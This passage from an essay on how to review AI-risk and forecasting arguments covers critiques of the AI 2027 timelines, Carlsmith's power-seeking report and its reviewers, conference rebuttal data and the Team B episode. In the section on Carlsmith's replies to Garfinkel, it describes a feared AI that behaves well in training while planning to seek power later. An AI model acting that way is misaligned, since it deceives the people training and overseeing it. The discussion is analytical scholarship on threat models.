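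The revision also fixed one of titotal's complaints before he made it public, by letting the 10% vary from run to run. Other changes led to new disputes. In the original, the curve either accelerated from the start or never accelerated. In the revision, it accelerated immediately in about a quarter of runs, never in about a tenth, and at some later point in the rest. Titotal couldn't see why growth should be steady today and then start accelerating for reasons unrelated to AI doing AI research. The recent speed-up in METR's data could no longer support this later acceleration, because the new model treated current growth as steady in most runs.

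Lifland replied that the argument for acceleration is stronger for longer tasks. Going from 100-year to 1,000-year projects seems to him much easier than going from one-day to ten-day ones, but he was less sure that going from one-week to ten-week tasks is easier. That may be true, but no human has done a 100-year project alone, so nobody can check the comparison by trying it.

The revision kept the original formula for how AI speeds up research but fed its result through several new equations about researchers, computing power and accumulated knowledge. Most of these equations had no published explanation yet, and titotal wrote that he had neither the time nor the motivation to investigate them.

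### The length of the critique

The effort ratio is a critic's hours divided by the author's hours. Neither side has published its hours here, but titotal noted that his article was almost as long as the write-up he was criticising, which was one of five supplements to *AI 2027*. An equally thorough examination of the whole of *AI 2027* would presumably have been about as long as all the supplements together.

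Much of that length came from spelling out brief claims. The supplement introduces the superexponential curve in one sentence, and Titotal needed several pages to turn that sentence into an equation, plot it, show where it breaks down and answer each of the reasons offered for it. He also had to address both methods, because the team had answered Johnson's criticism of the first by saying they relied more on the second. Titotal showed that the second method still used a version of the curve for part of the forecast, about 18 months out of 42 on its central estimates.

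By contrast, Johnson had found the central problem by changing one number to something absurd. A critic can learn whether a model's output depends on the evidence by running it once with a ridiculous input, without understanding every equation. But Johnson's test would not have shown that the widely shared graph came from somewhere else, or that the code ignored the RE-Bench curve. Finding those faults required reading the code and comparing it with the write-up.

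A third reader had also opened the code, distrusted the curve and set its probability to about zero for his own purposes. He wrote afterwards that he hadn't noticed how strange the curve was, or found several of the other problems, until he read titotal's article. Of the three, the one who spent longest on the code seems to have found the most. Their experience fits one part of the model of reading time, that the hours have to belong to the same person. A hundred reviewers of *AI 2027* who spent two hours each may well have spent more time in total than titotal did, but each would have stopped at about the point where an insider begins to look for errors.

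The case fits the model less well in another respect. Titotal describes himself as having some familiarity with AI but no expertise, so he is closer to the model's outsider, whose strength is spotting false premises. He did question the team's shared premise that judgement could supply most of a forecast's numbers. But his clearest successes were technical. Any insider who added up the doubling times would have found the limit of 45 months. Titotal had long experience of checking computer models, which was more useful here than knowing the literature on AI. He had planned to ignore *AI 2027*, but it kept spreading, and its popularity annoyed him enough to put that experience to use.

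Long critiques also take time to answer. In his first reply, Lifland said that he and Kokotajlo had not had a chance to study titotal's section on how AI speeds up research. In that section, titotal argued that the formula, run backwards, implies that research in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate of the gain from AI tools was between 3% and 30%. Without the speed-up, Lifland's median in the original version of the second method would have been about four years later, so this objection was one of the most consequential in the article, as well as one of the hardest to check.

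## What the author's right of reply does to the findings

Lifland checked titotal's critique before publication, replied below it, and was on the team that decided how much its corrections were worth. These are separate powers, and each changes what other people can learn from a review. An author's right of reply is whatever the author may do in response to a critic, and it can include four powers.

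| Power | What it removes | What it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a critique before publication | Misreadings, and also objections the critic expects to lose | Accurate statements of the author's claims |
| Answering beside each comment | The critic's uninterrupted case | Clarified claims and admitted gaps |
| Having the last word | The critic's answer to the author's defence | The author's position after hearing the objection |
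| Deciding what counts as an error, or which reviews to publish | Objections to the author's whole approach, and unwelcome reviews | A list of corrections the author accepts |

### Objections that vanish before publication

Suppose a critic sends an author ten objections. Four are misreadings, three are sound and easy to defend, and three are sound but hard to prove. The author disputes all ten in private. The critic withdraws the four misreadings, and also the three that are hard to prove, because he doesn't want to lose an argument in public. The published review has no mistakes, but it is missing half of the sound objections, and readers can't tell that they ever existed.

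In AI strategy, many of the important objections are probably hard to prove. A critic can demonstrate an arithmetic mistake, but one who doubts a premise about how superhuman systems will behave has no such systems to point to, so the author can call the doubt speculative. The premise is equally speculative, but the critic is the one trying to get something published. Outsiders are especially likely to drop an objection, since an insider can tell them that the community dealt with their point years ago.

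Carlsmith doesn't seem to have edited his reviewers in this way. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, a sentence in Garfinkel's review contrasts two things in almost identical words, and Carlsmith asks beneath it whether a "not" is missing. Asking Garfinkel privately would have fixed the sentence. Leaving the slip and the question in place does no harm, and it suggests that nobody edited the rest.

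The reviewers also had some control over publication. The form ended by asking whether Open Philanthropy could publish their answers and names, so they could answer frankly before deciding. The drawback is that reviewers who don't want a public connection with the subject can drop out of the record, as the academic economist did. Any comments that reviewers sent privately to Open Philanthropy's staff got no reply from Carlsmith, but other readers can't see them.

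### Thirty replies to Garfinkel

Carlsmith wrote about thirty replies into Garfinkel's review. The most useful ones show what his own argument depends on.

Garfinkel had asked how training something like a personal assistant could ever produce a system that conquers the world. He argued that if trainers penalise every violent or coercive act, the system would have to pass through many intermediate stages, including clumsy attempts at conquest, and people would have to keep rewarding worse and worse behaviour. Carlsmith replied that he feared a system that behaves well during training because it plans to seek power later. Training would then reward the good behaviour and leave the plan intact, so he wasn't relying on trainers rewarding visibly bad behaviour. He called this "a pretty specific kind of story" and said it was worth being clear about how much of his case rested on it. He added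 that he would feel much better if he knew such deception would never occur. A critic who read only the report could have spent days attacking a claim that Carlsmith didn't rely on.

In other replies, Carlsmith defended his definitions. Garfinkel had suggested a shorter definition of an APS system, as one that can accurately predict that certain actions would probably give it great and lasting power over its users. Carlsmith gave two reasons for keeping his own. The shorter version would include a system that only draws up plans for other people and pursues no objectives itself. It would also exclude a system that is very capable by 2021 standards but can't gain much power because everyone else has equally capable defences. Readers can check both reasons against the definitions, and they seem right.

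Carlsmith's answer about modular systems was less conclusive. Garfinkel thought that in an AI made of many parts, trouble might come from how people connected the parts rather than from how they trained each one. Keeping humans involved at certain points would then be a more promising safeguard. Carlsmith called this "an important and useful point", but replied that if people need machine learning for basic mental tasks, most of the useful thinking will probably happen inside the parts. He also hesitated to limit the report to single systems, because readers might then decide that AI will be modular and that none of his worries apply.

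In some defences, the author also conceded part of the critic's case. Garfinkel's example of a harmless planner was a couch potato, who makes plans and understands power but mostly wants to play video games. Carlsmith answered that the hard task is to build a couch potato that also far outperforms humans at science, strategy and persuasion. But he added that many excellent scientists are like couch potatoes in other respects, and that it isn't hard to imagine making them better at science without making them seek more power, which supports Garfinkel's objection.

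The document doesn't include Garfinkel's answers to these replies, so Carlsmith has the last word on every point. This matters most where they failed to understand each other. Writers on AI risk often point out that evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, yet humans use contraception. Garfinkel found this fairly reassuring, since a single-minded drive to spread genes would have suggested that designers have little freedom to shape an AI's goals. Carlsmith wrote that he didn't think he had understood the point, and restated why the example worried him. Someone skimming the page may assume that his explanation answered Garfinkel's objection.

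### Soares answers back

Soares's critique went one round further. *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* includes Carlsmith's replies in the text, with Soares's answers beneath many of them. Soares wrote his answers quickly and didn't want to clean them up, so Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, summarised some of them.

The extra round changed several claims. Soares had argued that people could once name specific things AI would have to do before it came close to human ability, and that by 2021 they could name only intangibles. Carlsmith asked whether he would really have listed image recognition and Go beforehand. Soares admitted to slight exaggeration and turned his general impression into a testable claim, that certain kinds of theorem-proving would come "just before the end".

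Another of Soares's answers narrowed his position. He had claimed that AI's abilities would jump as its thinking improved, because understanding 90% of how to build microscopic machines doesn't give anyone machines with 90% of the effect. Carlsmith pointed to aeroplanes, which flew a few hundred feet in 1903 and improved gradually until they could cross the Atlantic. Soares replied that most of a design would allow many impressive things, but wouldn't let anyone "90%-save the world". This claim is easier to defend, but if a partly successful system can do impressive things, it can presumably also do serious damage short of extinction, and Soares thought such accidents unlikely. Carlsmith didn't press this point in his reply.

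They also clarified where they disagreed about accidents. Carlsmith imagined a rogue AI that crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people before governments stopped it by turning off the whole internet. He expected this to lead to research bans and even threats of war over large computing centres. Soares accepted that such an event might be enough to change minds, but thought an AI was very unlikely to do that much harm and no more. Carlsmith found Soares's example of virus research after COVID-19 fairly compelling. He was also considering whether to treat a trillion-dollar disaster and a complete loss of control as more closely linked than his report had.

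Bensinger's summaries let Soares reply without spending more time, but they leave readers with Carlsmith's own words and, often, a colleague's paraphrase of Soares, labelled "partial". Readers can't know whether the omitted parts were repetitions, asides or further concessions.

A reply also lets an author decide which disagreements to pursue. Soares ended his case for early AI by offering to bet. Carlsmith answered that debating dates wasn't the best use of their time, since he had spent little of the report on them. He was open to betting but wanted to work out his own view first. This was reasonable, but it left unresolved the gap between his 65% probability of advanced AI by 2070 and Soares's 85%.

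In the comments, a reader regretted that both men had also passed over inner alignment, the question of whether a trained system ends up with the goal its training rewarded. He suspected that this was the main source of disagreement about AI risk, and complained that they seemed happy to agree to disagree. Another commenter thought that optimism about global coordination mattered more. Two people who answer each other point by point can easily leave out a question because their exchange can continue without it.

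### What conference rebuttals change

Nobody has counted how often replies change critics' minds about AI strategy. But computer science conferences let authors reply to their reviewers before a decision, and researchers have compared the reviewers' scores before and after those replies.

*Does My Rebuttal Matter?* (Gao, Eger and colleagues, 2019) examines the 2018 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading conference on language technology. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) examines two years of ICLR, a large machine learning conference that publishes all its reviews.

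| Conference | Reviews compared | Score raised | Score lowered | Score unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL 2018 | 3,870 | 6% | 6% | 87% |
| ICLR 2024 | 26,878 | 17% | 1% | 81% |
| ICLR 2025 | 46,353 | 23% | 1% | 75% |

Most reviewers kept their scores in all three cases. At ACL the rises and falls cancelled out, while at ICLR in 2025 about 17 scores rose for every one that fell. Perhaps ICLR's longer public exchanges gave authors more chances to persuade reviewers, or perhaps they wore reviewers down. We can't tell which from the scores.

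The changes may not have come from the authors' answers. Gao and colleagues trained a program to predict whether each ACL reviewer would raise, lower or keep a score, and rated its predictions from 0 to 1, giving the three outcomes equal weight. Always guessing "no change" gave 0.30. Using only the text of the author's response gave 0.34, using only the reviewers' scores gave 0.53, and using both gave 0.54. Reviewers who changed their scores mostly moved them towards the other reviewers' average. The author's response had a small effect, which was larger for borderline papers.

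Gao and colleagues call this conformity, but a reviewer may also change a score because a colleague has noticed something real. Experimental evidence is mixed. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which 47% of reviewers changed their scores after seeing scores from invented colleagues, and a randomised trial at another conference that found no sign of herding in reviewers' discussions. Kargaran and colleagues found that many of the changes at ICLR, mostly increases, came within an hour of the reviews' release, when few authors could have replied. Disagreement between reviewers of the same paper fell by 9% to 10% over the whole process. *Paper Copilot* (2025), which tracks scores over time, reports that agreement at ICLR 2025 fell sharply when discussion opened, so reviewers seem to have diverged before they converged.

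Authors often suspect that reviewers refuse to change their minds. Liu and colleagues tested this on 108 computer scientists, most of them doctoral students. Each reviewed a fake paper about software that spots untrustworthy products online. An animated graph showed the paper's main result. Half of the participants saw the graph frozen on its first frame, where users' ratings rose only from 2.21 to 2.23 on a five-point scale. After these participants submitted their reviews, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault and asked them to reload the page. They then saw the full animation, which showed a rise to 2.63, and could revise their scores. The other half saw the working graph from the start.

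After seeing the correction, reviewers raised their average overall score from 5.52 to 5.91 out of 10, while a comparison group that had never seen the fault gave 6.04. The reviewers closed about three quarters of the gap, and the remaining difference was well within chance, so the scores give no clear evidence that reviewers cling to their first opinions. On the question about the evidence itself, they closed the whole gap. Still, 39 of the 54 people who saw the correction left their overall score unchanged, which can be a fair response because many reviewers never gave the faulty part much weight.

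The trial was too small to rule out a modest reluctance to change. It was designed to detect a difference of 0.25, and the scores varied more than expected, so it could easily have missed a real difference of 0.13. Liu and colleagues also made it as easy as possible for participants to change their minds, since nobody was to blame for the fault, the correction was beyond dispute, and no colleague or author was watching. By contrast, a named critic of an AI strategy argument has a published opinion to defend, and the author's correction is usually open to dispute.

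Part of the pattern at real conferences comes from reviewers not replying. At ICLR 2025, reviewers joined the discussion in 87% of cases where they raised a score, but in only 39% of cases where they kept it, so many authors were answering reviewers who never responded. Score increases more often followed clarifications backed by evidence than vague defences. Gao and colleagues noticed a similar contrast in ACL authors' answers. Weak answers were usually polite, admitted the fault and promised to fix it without saying how, while strong ones were longer and more specific, and often disagreed with the reviewer.

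Authors often break promises they make in rebuttals. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI tools for research, cites an audit which found that authors at ICLR 2025 made an average of 11.8 commitments per paper in their rebuttals and left about a quarter of them, or roughly three per paper, unfulfilled in the final version. Missing experiments were among the most common failures. This happened even though anyone could compare the rebuttal with the published text.

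### Where nobody decides

At a conference, an organiser called an area chair reads the reviews and the author's reply, then recommends whether to accept the paper. The chair can overrule a reviewer who has misread the paper, or notice that the author has avoided a reviewer's question. AI strategy arguments rarely have anyone in this role. The author publishes regardless of what the critics think, and the exchange ends when someone runs out of time.

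The critic usually runs out of time to reply before the author does. A reviewer who spent an afternoon on a report and then received thirty replies would need another afternoon to answer them, while the author has been thinking about the report for months. The author can have the last word simply by having more time, and readers may mistake the critic's silence for agreement.

Conference data also measure scores, which don't show whether an objection was correct. A reviewer who gives way to a confident but wrong author looks the same as one who has learned something. AI strategy reviews don't even have before-and-after scores, because critics seldom give their probabilities again after reading the reply. Garfinkel's review contains one set of numbers, so it doesn't show whether Carlsmith's answers changed his mind.

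The lack of a judge matters most when the author decides what counts as an error. The AI 2027 team's bounty rewarded factual corrections and anything that changed the authors' minds. Under such rules, a critic can easily collect the bounty for pointing out a mislabelled graph, but one who thinks nobody should forecast this way has to persuade the people who chose the method. The team did pay titotal more than its standard rate, so the weakness is in the rules, not in how the team applied them.

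### A statement both sides signed

In April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, which argued that AI would transform the world over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions are slow to adopt new tools. They contrasted this with an outlook that treats AI as something like a separate species. That July the AI Futures Project published a reply arguing that people were adopting AI much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor allowed and that AI with superhuman abilities would be far from normal.

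In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an article with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, another *AI 2027* author, setting out what they agreed on. Much of it concerned the word "normal", which the AI Futures Project had taken to cover AI of any ability, including systems that surpass people at everything. Narayanan and Kapoor now agreed that strong AGI, meaning AI that can match people in all areas, would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it in the near future. They had opposed an outlook that seemed to treat AI itself as extraordinary. The *AI 2027* authors agreed that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI existed, and that it might not exist by the end of the decade.

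This narrows a disagreement about the nature of AI to one about whether and when AI will reach a threshold. A reader of the earlier exchange might have taken the speed of a chatbot's adoption as evidence for one side. Both sides now expect today's AI to spread more or less as other technologies have, so that evidence matters less than progress towards strong AGI.

The two teams also agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI systems should not control critical infrastructure, that companies should be more open about their work, and that a secret, runaway acceleration of AI research would be dangerous. They still disagreed about how soon strong AGI is likely to come, how fast its effects would follow, and broader policy. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued for making society more resilient to many kinds of harm and against trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands.

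Both sides must approve every sentence of a joint statement. This removes misreadings more thoroughly than a reply does, because each side checks the description of its own view. It also removes the strongest objections, which the side being criticized won't sign. Someone who considers an event unlikely also concedes little by agreeing on what would follow from it. An author who wants to know what is wrong with an argument will learn more from the July reply than from the November article, but should read the article first to see which parts of the reply still apply.

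### How much reply to allow

One argument for generous reply rights is that critics often misread. Gyges's mistake about the 50% speed-up took one sentence to correct, and Liu and colleagues' trial suggests that people adjust when a correction is clear. Authors are also the only people who can say what they rely on. Garfinkel could not have learned how much weight Carlsmith put on deception just by reading carefully. Liu and colleagues also report that 96% of authors surveyed at one programming conference thought they should be able to answer their reviewers, while only 44% found their reviews constructive and professional.

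The argument against these rights is that they favour whoever has more time, knows the subject better and has more at stake, which is nearly always the author. A critic who expects a public answer to every line may write only what is safe, or nothing. An author can easily promise to clarify something later, and a courteous reply can make an unanswered objection look settled.

These problems come mostly from private checking, from replies the critic has no time to answer, and from authors judging their own errors. Authors can correct misreadings in public without any of these. They should have the final say about what they meant, provided that the clarified claim still supports the conclusion. But they are badly placed to judge whether an objection to that claim fails, so the critic should be able to answer last, with help from someone like Bensinger if time is short. Any objection the critic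 withdraws should stay on the page, with the reason for withdrawing it.

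## Putting together a panel of critics

An author who can get 40 hours of critics' time can use the model of reading time to decide roughly how to divide it between insiders and outsiders. In the model, an outsider needs 12 hours to learn the argument and an insider needs 2, but the outsider is quicker to find a false premise that insiders take for granted. The table compares four ways to divide the 40 hours. The model's numbers are invented, and the last column assumes that finding one error doesn't affect the chance of finding the other.

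| Panel | Finds the slip | Finds the false premise | Finds both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four insiders, 10 hours each | 96% | 15% | 14% |
| One insider, 40 hours | 98% | 17% | 17% |
| One outsider, 40 hours | 61% | 85% | 51% |
| One insider for 10 hours and one outsider for 30 | 75% | 71% | 54% |

Insiders seldom find the false premise, however they divide the time. Giving 10 of the outsider's hours to an insider raises the chance of catching the slip by about 15 percentage points and lowers the chance of catching the premise by about 13. The choice between the outsider alone and the mixed panel depends on which error would do more damage. If the conclusion would still hold despite a slip but not a false premise, the outsider alone is better.

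This ranking depends heavily on the outsider's reading time. The next table shows the chance of finding both errors as that time changes.

| Outsider's reading time | Four insiders | One outsider | One insider and one outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 14% | 64% | 67% |
| 12 hours | 14% | 51% | 54% |
| 24 hours | 14% | 27% | 23% |
| 30 hours | 14% | 14% | 2% |

An outsider might need only 4 hours of reading if the author writes in the critic's own language, as Davidson did for the growth economists. If the reading takes more than about 18 hours, the mixed panel does worse than the single outsider, because its outsider has too little of the 30 hours left for criticism, and if it takes 30 hours, there is no time left at all. An author with a long argument full of special terms should therefore avoid splitting a small budget.

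The author could also shorten the reading by writing a guide for outsiders. If the guide cut it from 12 hours to 8, the mixed panel's chance of finding the false premise would rise from 71% to 78%. But the guide will probably present the premise as the author sees it. If it also made the outsider take twice as long to doubt the premise, the chance would fall to 54%, so a glossary is safer than a summary of why the argument works.

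### Who appoints the critics

With the same 40 hours, a panel can reach very different findings depending on who chooses its members. In the 1970s the American intelligence agencies regularly produced a joint National Intelligence Estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, made up of advisers from outside the agencies, thought these estimates understated Soviet progress.

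According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), the board's chairman proposed a competing analysis to President Ford in August 1975. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, suggested that the board first examine a current estimate. The board found weaknesses in it and asked again in April 1976. By then George Bush, the future president, had replaced Colby, and he agreed.

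Members of the board helped choose three outside teams. Two studied technical questions. The third, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives and is the group people now usually mean by "Team B". Its report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), openly states that the organisers picked analysts known to take "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. Their task was to see whether they could make a good case that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the estimates allowed. Nobody asked them whether the estimates exaggerated the threat. They had at most twelve weeks, which they admitted was too little.

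Pipes's Team B accused the agencies of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought like American ones. Americans generally regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, but Team B argued that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win one. It also argued that they were seeking superiority and that the needs of the civilian economy would not restrain them. It thought the threat might peak between 1980 and 1983.

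Raymond Garthoff, a scholar of Soviet military policy, reviewed the Team B exercise in CIA's *Watching the Bear* after the government had declassified most of the records. He concluded that "virtually all" of Team B's criticisms were wrong. All of its specific errors overstated the threat. Team B expected perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the Soviet Union had 235. It worried about a mobile missile, the SS-16, that the Soviet Union never deployed. Soviet leaders had also just cut the rate of their military spending, and did not raise it for nine years. The CIA published Garthoff's account and had been Team B's main target, so the setting was not neutral, but that doesn't change the bomber count.

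Team B's reasoning about submarines shows what a panel without a doubter can miss. The Soviet Union had spent heavily on detecting American submarines without using sound, but American intelligence had found no such system in service. Team B suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one. Secrecy could explain why nobody had seen it, so the lack of a sighting was only weak evidence against its existence. But the lack of a sighting could not be evidence for its existence, by the same rule that led Carlsmith to lower his estimate after the superforecasters' reviews.

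The advisory board had reasons to be suspicious. Garthoff notes that the 1964 estimate predicted 400 to 700 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1970, when there were 1,371. By the mid-1970s, however, the official estimates generally overstated the threat. The board was reacting to an old error, and the critics it appointed pushed the estimates further in the wrong direction.

Team B still has defenders. The commentary in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits it with exposing mirror-imaging and the habit of judging each weapons programme in isolation. Garthoff agrees that mirror-imaging had spoiled earlier estimates, such as those of Soviet missiles and bombers aimed at Europe and Asia. He thinks nobody can fully settle what Soviet leaders believed about winning a nuclear war, but he knows of no evidence that they expected to win one. *The Window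 of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) adds that a first strike would have been so uncertain that the ability to attempt one would probably have brought little political gain.

The Senate committee did not try to decide who had been right. It found that the two technical teams had contributed constructively through real exchanges with the agencies' analysts, but that the choice of members had "predetermined" the outcome on Soviet objectives. The agencies made matters worse by sending fairly junior specialists to argue with prestigious opponents. The committee wanted outside critiques to continue, but with broadly representative groups writing them.

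Three senators added their own views. Daniel Patrick Moynihan thought it reasonable to pick known critics, because the aim was to discover why earlier estimates had misled people. Malcolm Wallop wanted more competing teams, each making the best case it could, and objected that nobody can judge the quality of opposing arguments without asking which is true. But Gary Hart argued that choosing experts with known views and giving them a position to advocate had stifled more balanced estimates.

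Moynihan was right that people who already doubt an estimate are a good source of objections to it. But critics who all think it errs in the same direction will mostly find errors in that direction. The critics and the people who wrote the estimate can also overlook the same thing. The Senate committee complained that military hardware dominated both the official estimate and Team B's report. Ten years later the Soviet Union was weakening, and its new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was calling for radical disarmament. In Garthoff's view, the government had needed a more imaginative "Team C".

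If everyone on a panel thinks AI risk is overstated, or everyone thinks it is understated, the critics may find real faults in an argument, but the author won't learn whether those faults make the risk look too high or too low overall. Carlsmith's reviewers included people whose estimates were far above and far below his, which makes their objections more useful than the average of their estimates.

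### Journal review or public criticism

After titotal published his critique of AI 2027's timelines in June 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen called it excellent and said it vindicated his years of arguing that people who warn of AI disaster should use formal models and submit them to traditional peer review.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought the suggestion absurd. He saw titotal as the peer, titotal's article as the review, and the exchange as an example of the process working. He thought journals did this job badly. He disliked the word "bad" in titotal's title but thanked him for the substance.

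A commenter replied that Mowshowitz had overlooked the feature of journals that Cowen's proposal relied on. A journal's editor is independent of the authors, chooses anonymous reviewers before publication, and decides whether the authors' changes are good enough. Fewer people will read titotal's critique than will read AI 2027, and most readers who see pages of technical supplements will assume somebody has checked them. Journal review also doesn't prevent anyone from publishing a critique afterwards.

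Public criticism also tends to reach only arguments that spread widely, as AI 2027 did. Mowshowitz accepted this, advising anyone who wants peer review to earn it with views. But an argument can be influential without being widely read. A foundation may direct millions of dollars based on a report that a few hundred people have read, and no stranger will be motivated to rebuild the report's model.

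But a journal might not have caught the main errors either. The *BMJ*'s reviewers missed most of the errors planted in the papers they were given, and few journal reviewers would have rebuilt the model as titotal did. Review can also take many months, which is a long delay for a forecast about 2027.

The commenter's strongest point is about the editor. A member of the AI 2027 team later said the team had sent the timelines write-up to everyone who received later drafts of the scenario, but almost none of them had looked at it. The team also had not specifically asked the FutureSearch forecasters to comment on the model's structure, and nobody raised the criticisms that titotal made. An editor would have sent the write-up to somebody whose only task was to judge it.

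An author without a journal can ask someone else to act as editor, choosing the critics and reading their reports. But an editor who is independent of the author can still be biased. The board that wanted Team B was independent of the agencies, but it had already decided that their estimates were too mild. One remedy, borrowed from commercial arbitration, is for the author and a known opponent to name one critic each, and for those two critics to agree on a third. This takes only a few emails and makes it hard for either side to fill the panel with allies.

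### The order of work

A sensible order for working with the panel is to start with the insiders, check that the outsiders understand the argument, and then assign each outsider a specific premise to critique.

Insiders should go first because they can catch careless mistakes in a few hours. An outsider who finds an obvious mistake early may stop reading carefully, as some of the *BMJ*'s reviewers may have done. Insiders can also point out terms that outsiders will misunderstand.

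The drawback is that an argument becomes harder to change while insiders are polishing it. Kokotajlo's median date for advanced AI had moved from 2027 to 2028 before *AI 2027* came out. The team considered moving the story back a year, but decided that this would take a lot of work and change few of its implications. Their decision may have been right, but an outsider who objects to the framing of a nearly finished report will meet the same reluctance. Korinek's doubt about measuring growth in a human-centred way and Garfinkel's doubt about single AI systems were both objections to framing, which are easiest to act on before there is a draft. An author could therefore show an outsider a one-page list of premises at the start and ask only whether the question makes sense.

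A comprehension check, in which the critic restates the argument, should come next. It prevents most arguments over what the author meant, and it uses fairly little time. If it took 2 of the outsider's 30 hours on the mixed panel, the chance of finding the false premise would fall from 71% to 67%. Letting the author judge the restatement is a greater danger than the lost time. A defensive author can reject every version that makes the weak point visible, and a critic who has to keep rewriting the argument until its author is happy may start to find it natural. Someone else should judge the check, and the critic should write down any immediate objections beforehand. Readers can then see which objections the critic dropped because of a misreading and which merely faded as the argument became familiar.

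Assigning outsiders to specific premises saves reading time. An economist, for example, can judge the incentives to build AI without first learning what researchers mean by deceptive alignment. If learning the background for one premise took only 4 hours, an outsider with 10 hours would have a 33% chance of finding an error in it, rather than no chance. Assignment also prevents everyone from reading the same attractive part, as happened with the story in AI 2027.

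A panel of critics can focus on the right premises only if the author says which ones the conclusion rests on. After titotal's critique, one person involved in *AI 2027* argued that the timelines supplement had hardly influenced the team's beliefs. Kokotajlo thought this undersold the supplements. He said the team had put the results of its work on computing power directly into the scenario, but had used the final timelines model mostly as a sanity check. If the team had said so at publication, critics could have chosen which parts to spend their time on, and readers could have given the timelines supplement less weight as support for the date.

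Assigning critics to separate premises has a serious weakness, because some errors aren't in any single premise. Soares and Lifland objected to how Carlsmith had divided up his question, and a critic who saw only premise 4 could not have noticed this. Nobody will be assigned to an unstated premise either. At least one person should therefore read the whole argument, even though that person will spend the most time reading.

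### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

If no sincere critic is available, an author can ask a colleague to play devil's advocate and argue against a premise the colleague accepts. This takes little time because the colleague already has the context. It is also safe for the colleague, since nobody will take the objections as disloyalty. Cremer and Kemp's account of hostile reviews suggests that this protection can matter.

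In the model, if telling insiders to attack the false premise cut their average search for it from 200 hours to 40, four insiders with 10 hours each would find it 55% of the time rather than 15%. They would find both errors 53% of the time, about as often as the mixed panel. But whoever gives the assignment has to suspect the right premise first.

An assignment probably doesn't change what people notice that much. In a 2001 study of small groups, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a sincere dissenter stimulated more original thinking than someone assigned to play devil's advocate. A written review is a different setting, but the result isn't surprising. A person who holds a view knows which reasons persuaded her and can keep arguing after the author's first answer. A devil's advocate has to invent reasons and may be relieved when the author has a reply.

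A sincere critic can still be unfair. As far as anyone can tell, Pipes and his colleagues believed what they wrote, but the board had also assigned them a position to argue. This combination may be worse than either alone, because a sincere critic without an assigned position is free to report that a premise turned out to be sound. An author should therefore tell dissenters that "I looked and found nothing" is an acceptable finding, and should use devil's advocates only for premises that no available critic doubts.

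### AI systems as critics

AI systems can now supply hours of criticism very cheaply. They have read widely in economics, history and law as well as AI safety, so they need little time to learn an argument's vocabulary. Taken literally, the model of reading time implies that they would be excellent critics. Even a critic as slow as the insider to doubt a shared premise would have a 99% chance of finding it after 1,000 hours of searching, and 1,000 hours of an AI system's work is affordable.

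That figure assumes that each extra hour of searching is independent of the earlier ones. A system that takes a premise for granted on its first reading may well do so on its thousandth, and using several different systems helps less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared the mistakes of hundreds of models. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, despite having no publicly stated link. More accurate models also tended to make more similar mistakes, so an author who picks the best model from each company will tend to get critics that fail in the same places.

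A panel that decides by majority vote can do worse than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) describes a test of 15 models on legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so on about one question in seven, some model was right and the majority was wrong.

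An author should therefore collect objections from AI critics without counting how many of them agree, because an objection that only one model raises may be the valuable one. A person then has to sort the good objections from the bad. If 15 models raise 10 objections each and each objection takes 10 minutes to check, the checking takes 25 hours, more than half of the original budget.

Objections are much quicker to check when the author can test them directly. An AI system could recompute the totals in a report, run a forecasting model with absurd inputs as Johnson did, or compare a model's code with its description. The author could confirm each result by rerunning the calculation. If an AI system reliably found the slips this way, the author would no longer need insiders for that job, and all 40 human hours could go to the outsider, who has an 85% chance of finding the false premise.

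*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, a computer science conference, where an AI system gave feedback on more than 20,000 reviews. To reduce uninformative reviews, the system flagged comments with certain kinds of problems to the reviewer, who could revise the review or ignore the advice. An author with a panel could also keep humans as the critics and use a similar system to ask an outsider which sentence an objection refers to, before the author can argue with it.

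AAAI, another large AI conference, went further and piloted AI reviewing for its 2026 meeting, as Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*. Conference reviewers mostly judge whether a paper's methods support its results. If AI systems did this well, it would be good evidence that they catch slips, but much weaker evidence that they question a whole field's assumptions.

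AI systems may also help people who disagree to organise their dispute. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues (2026) worked with two camps of psychologists. People tend to overestimate the share of minority faces in a crowd of pictures, and the camps disagreed about whether they do so even more when the faces belong to a minority in their own community. Language models extracted each camp's claims, identified the central disagreements and drafted experiments. The researchers refined the drafts and ran two experiments, in which people did overestimate more for minorities in their own community. The two camps' confidence in the main hypotheses then converged.

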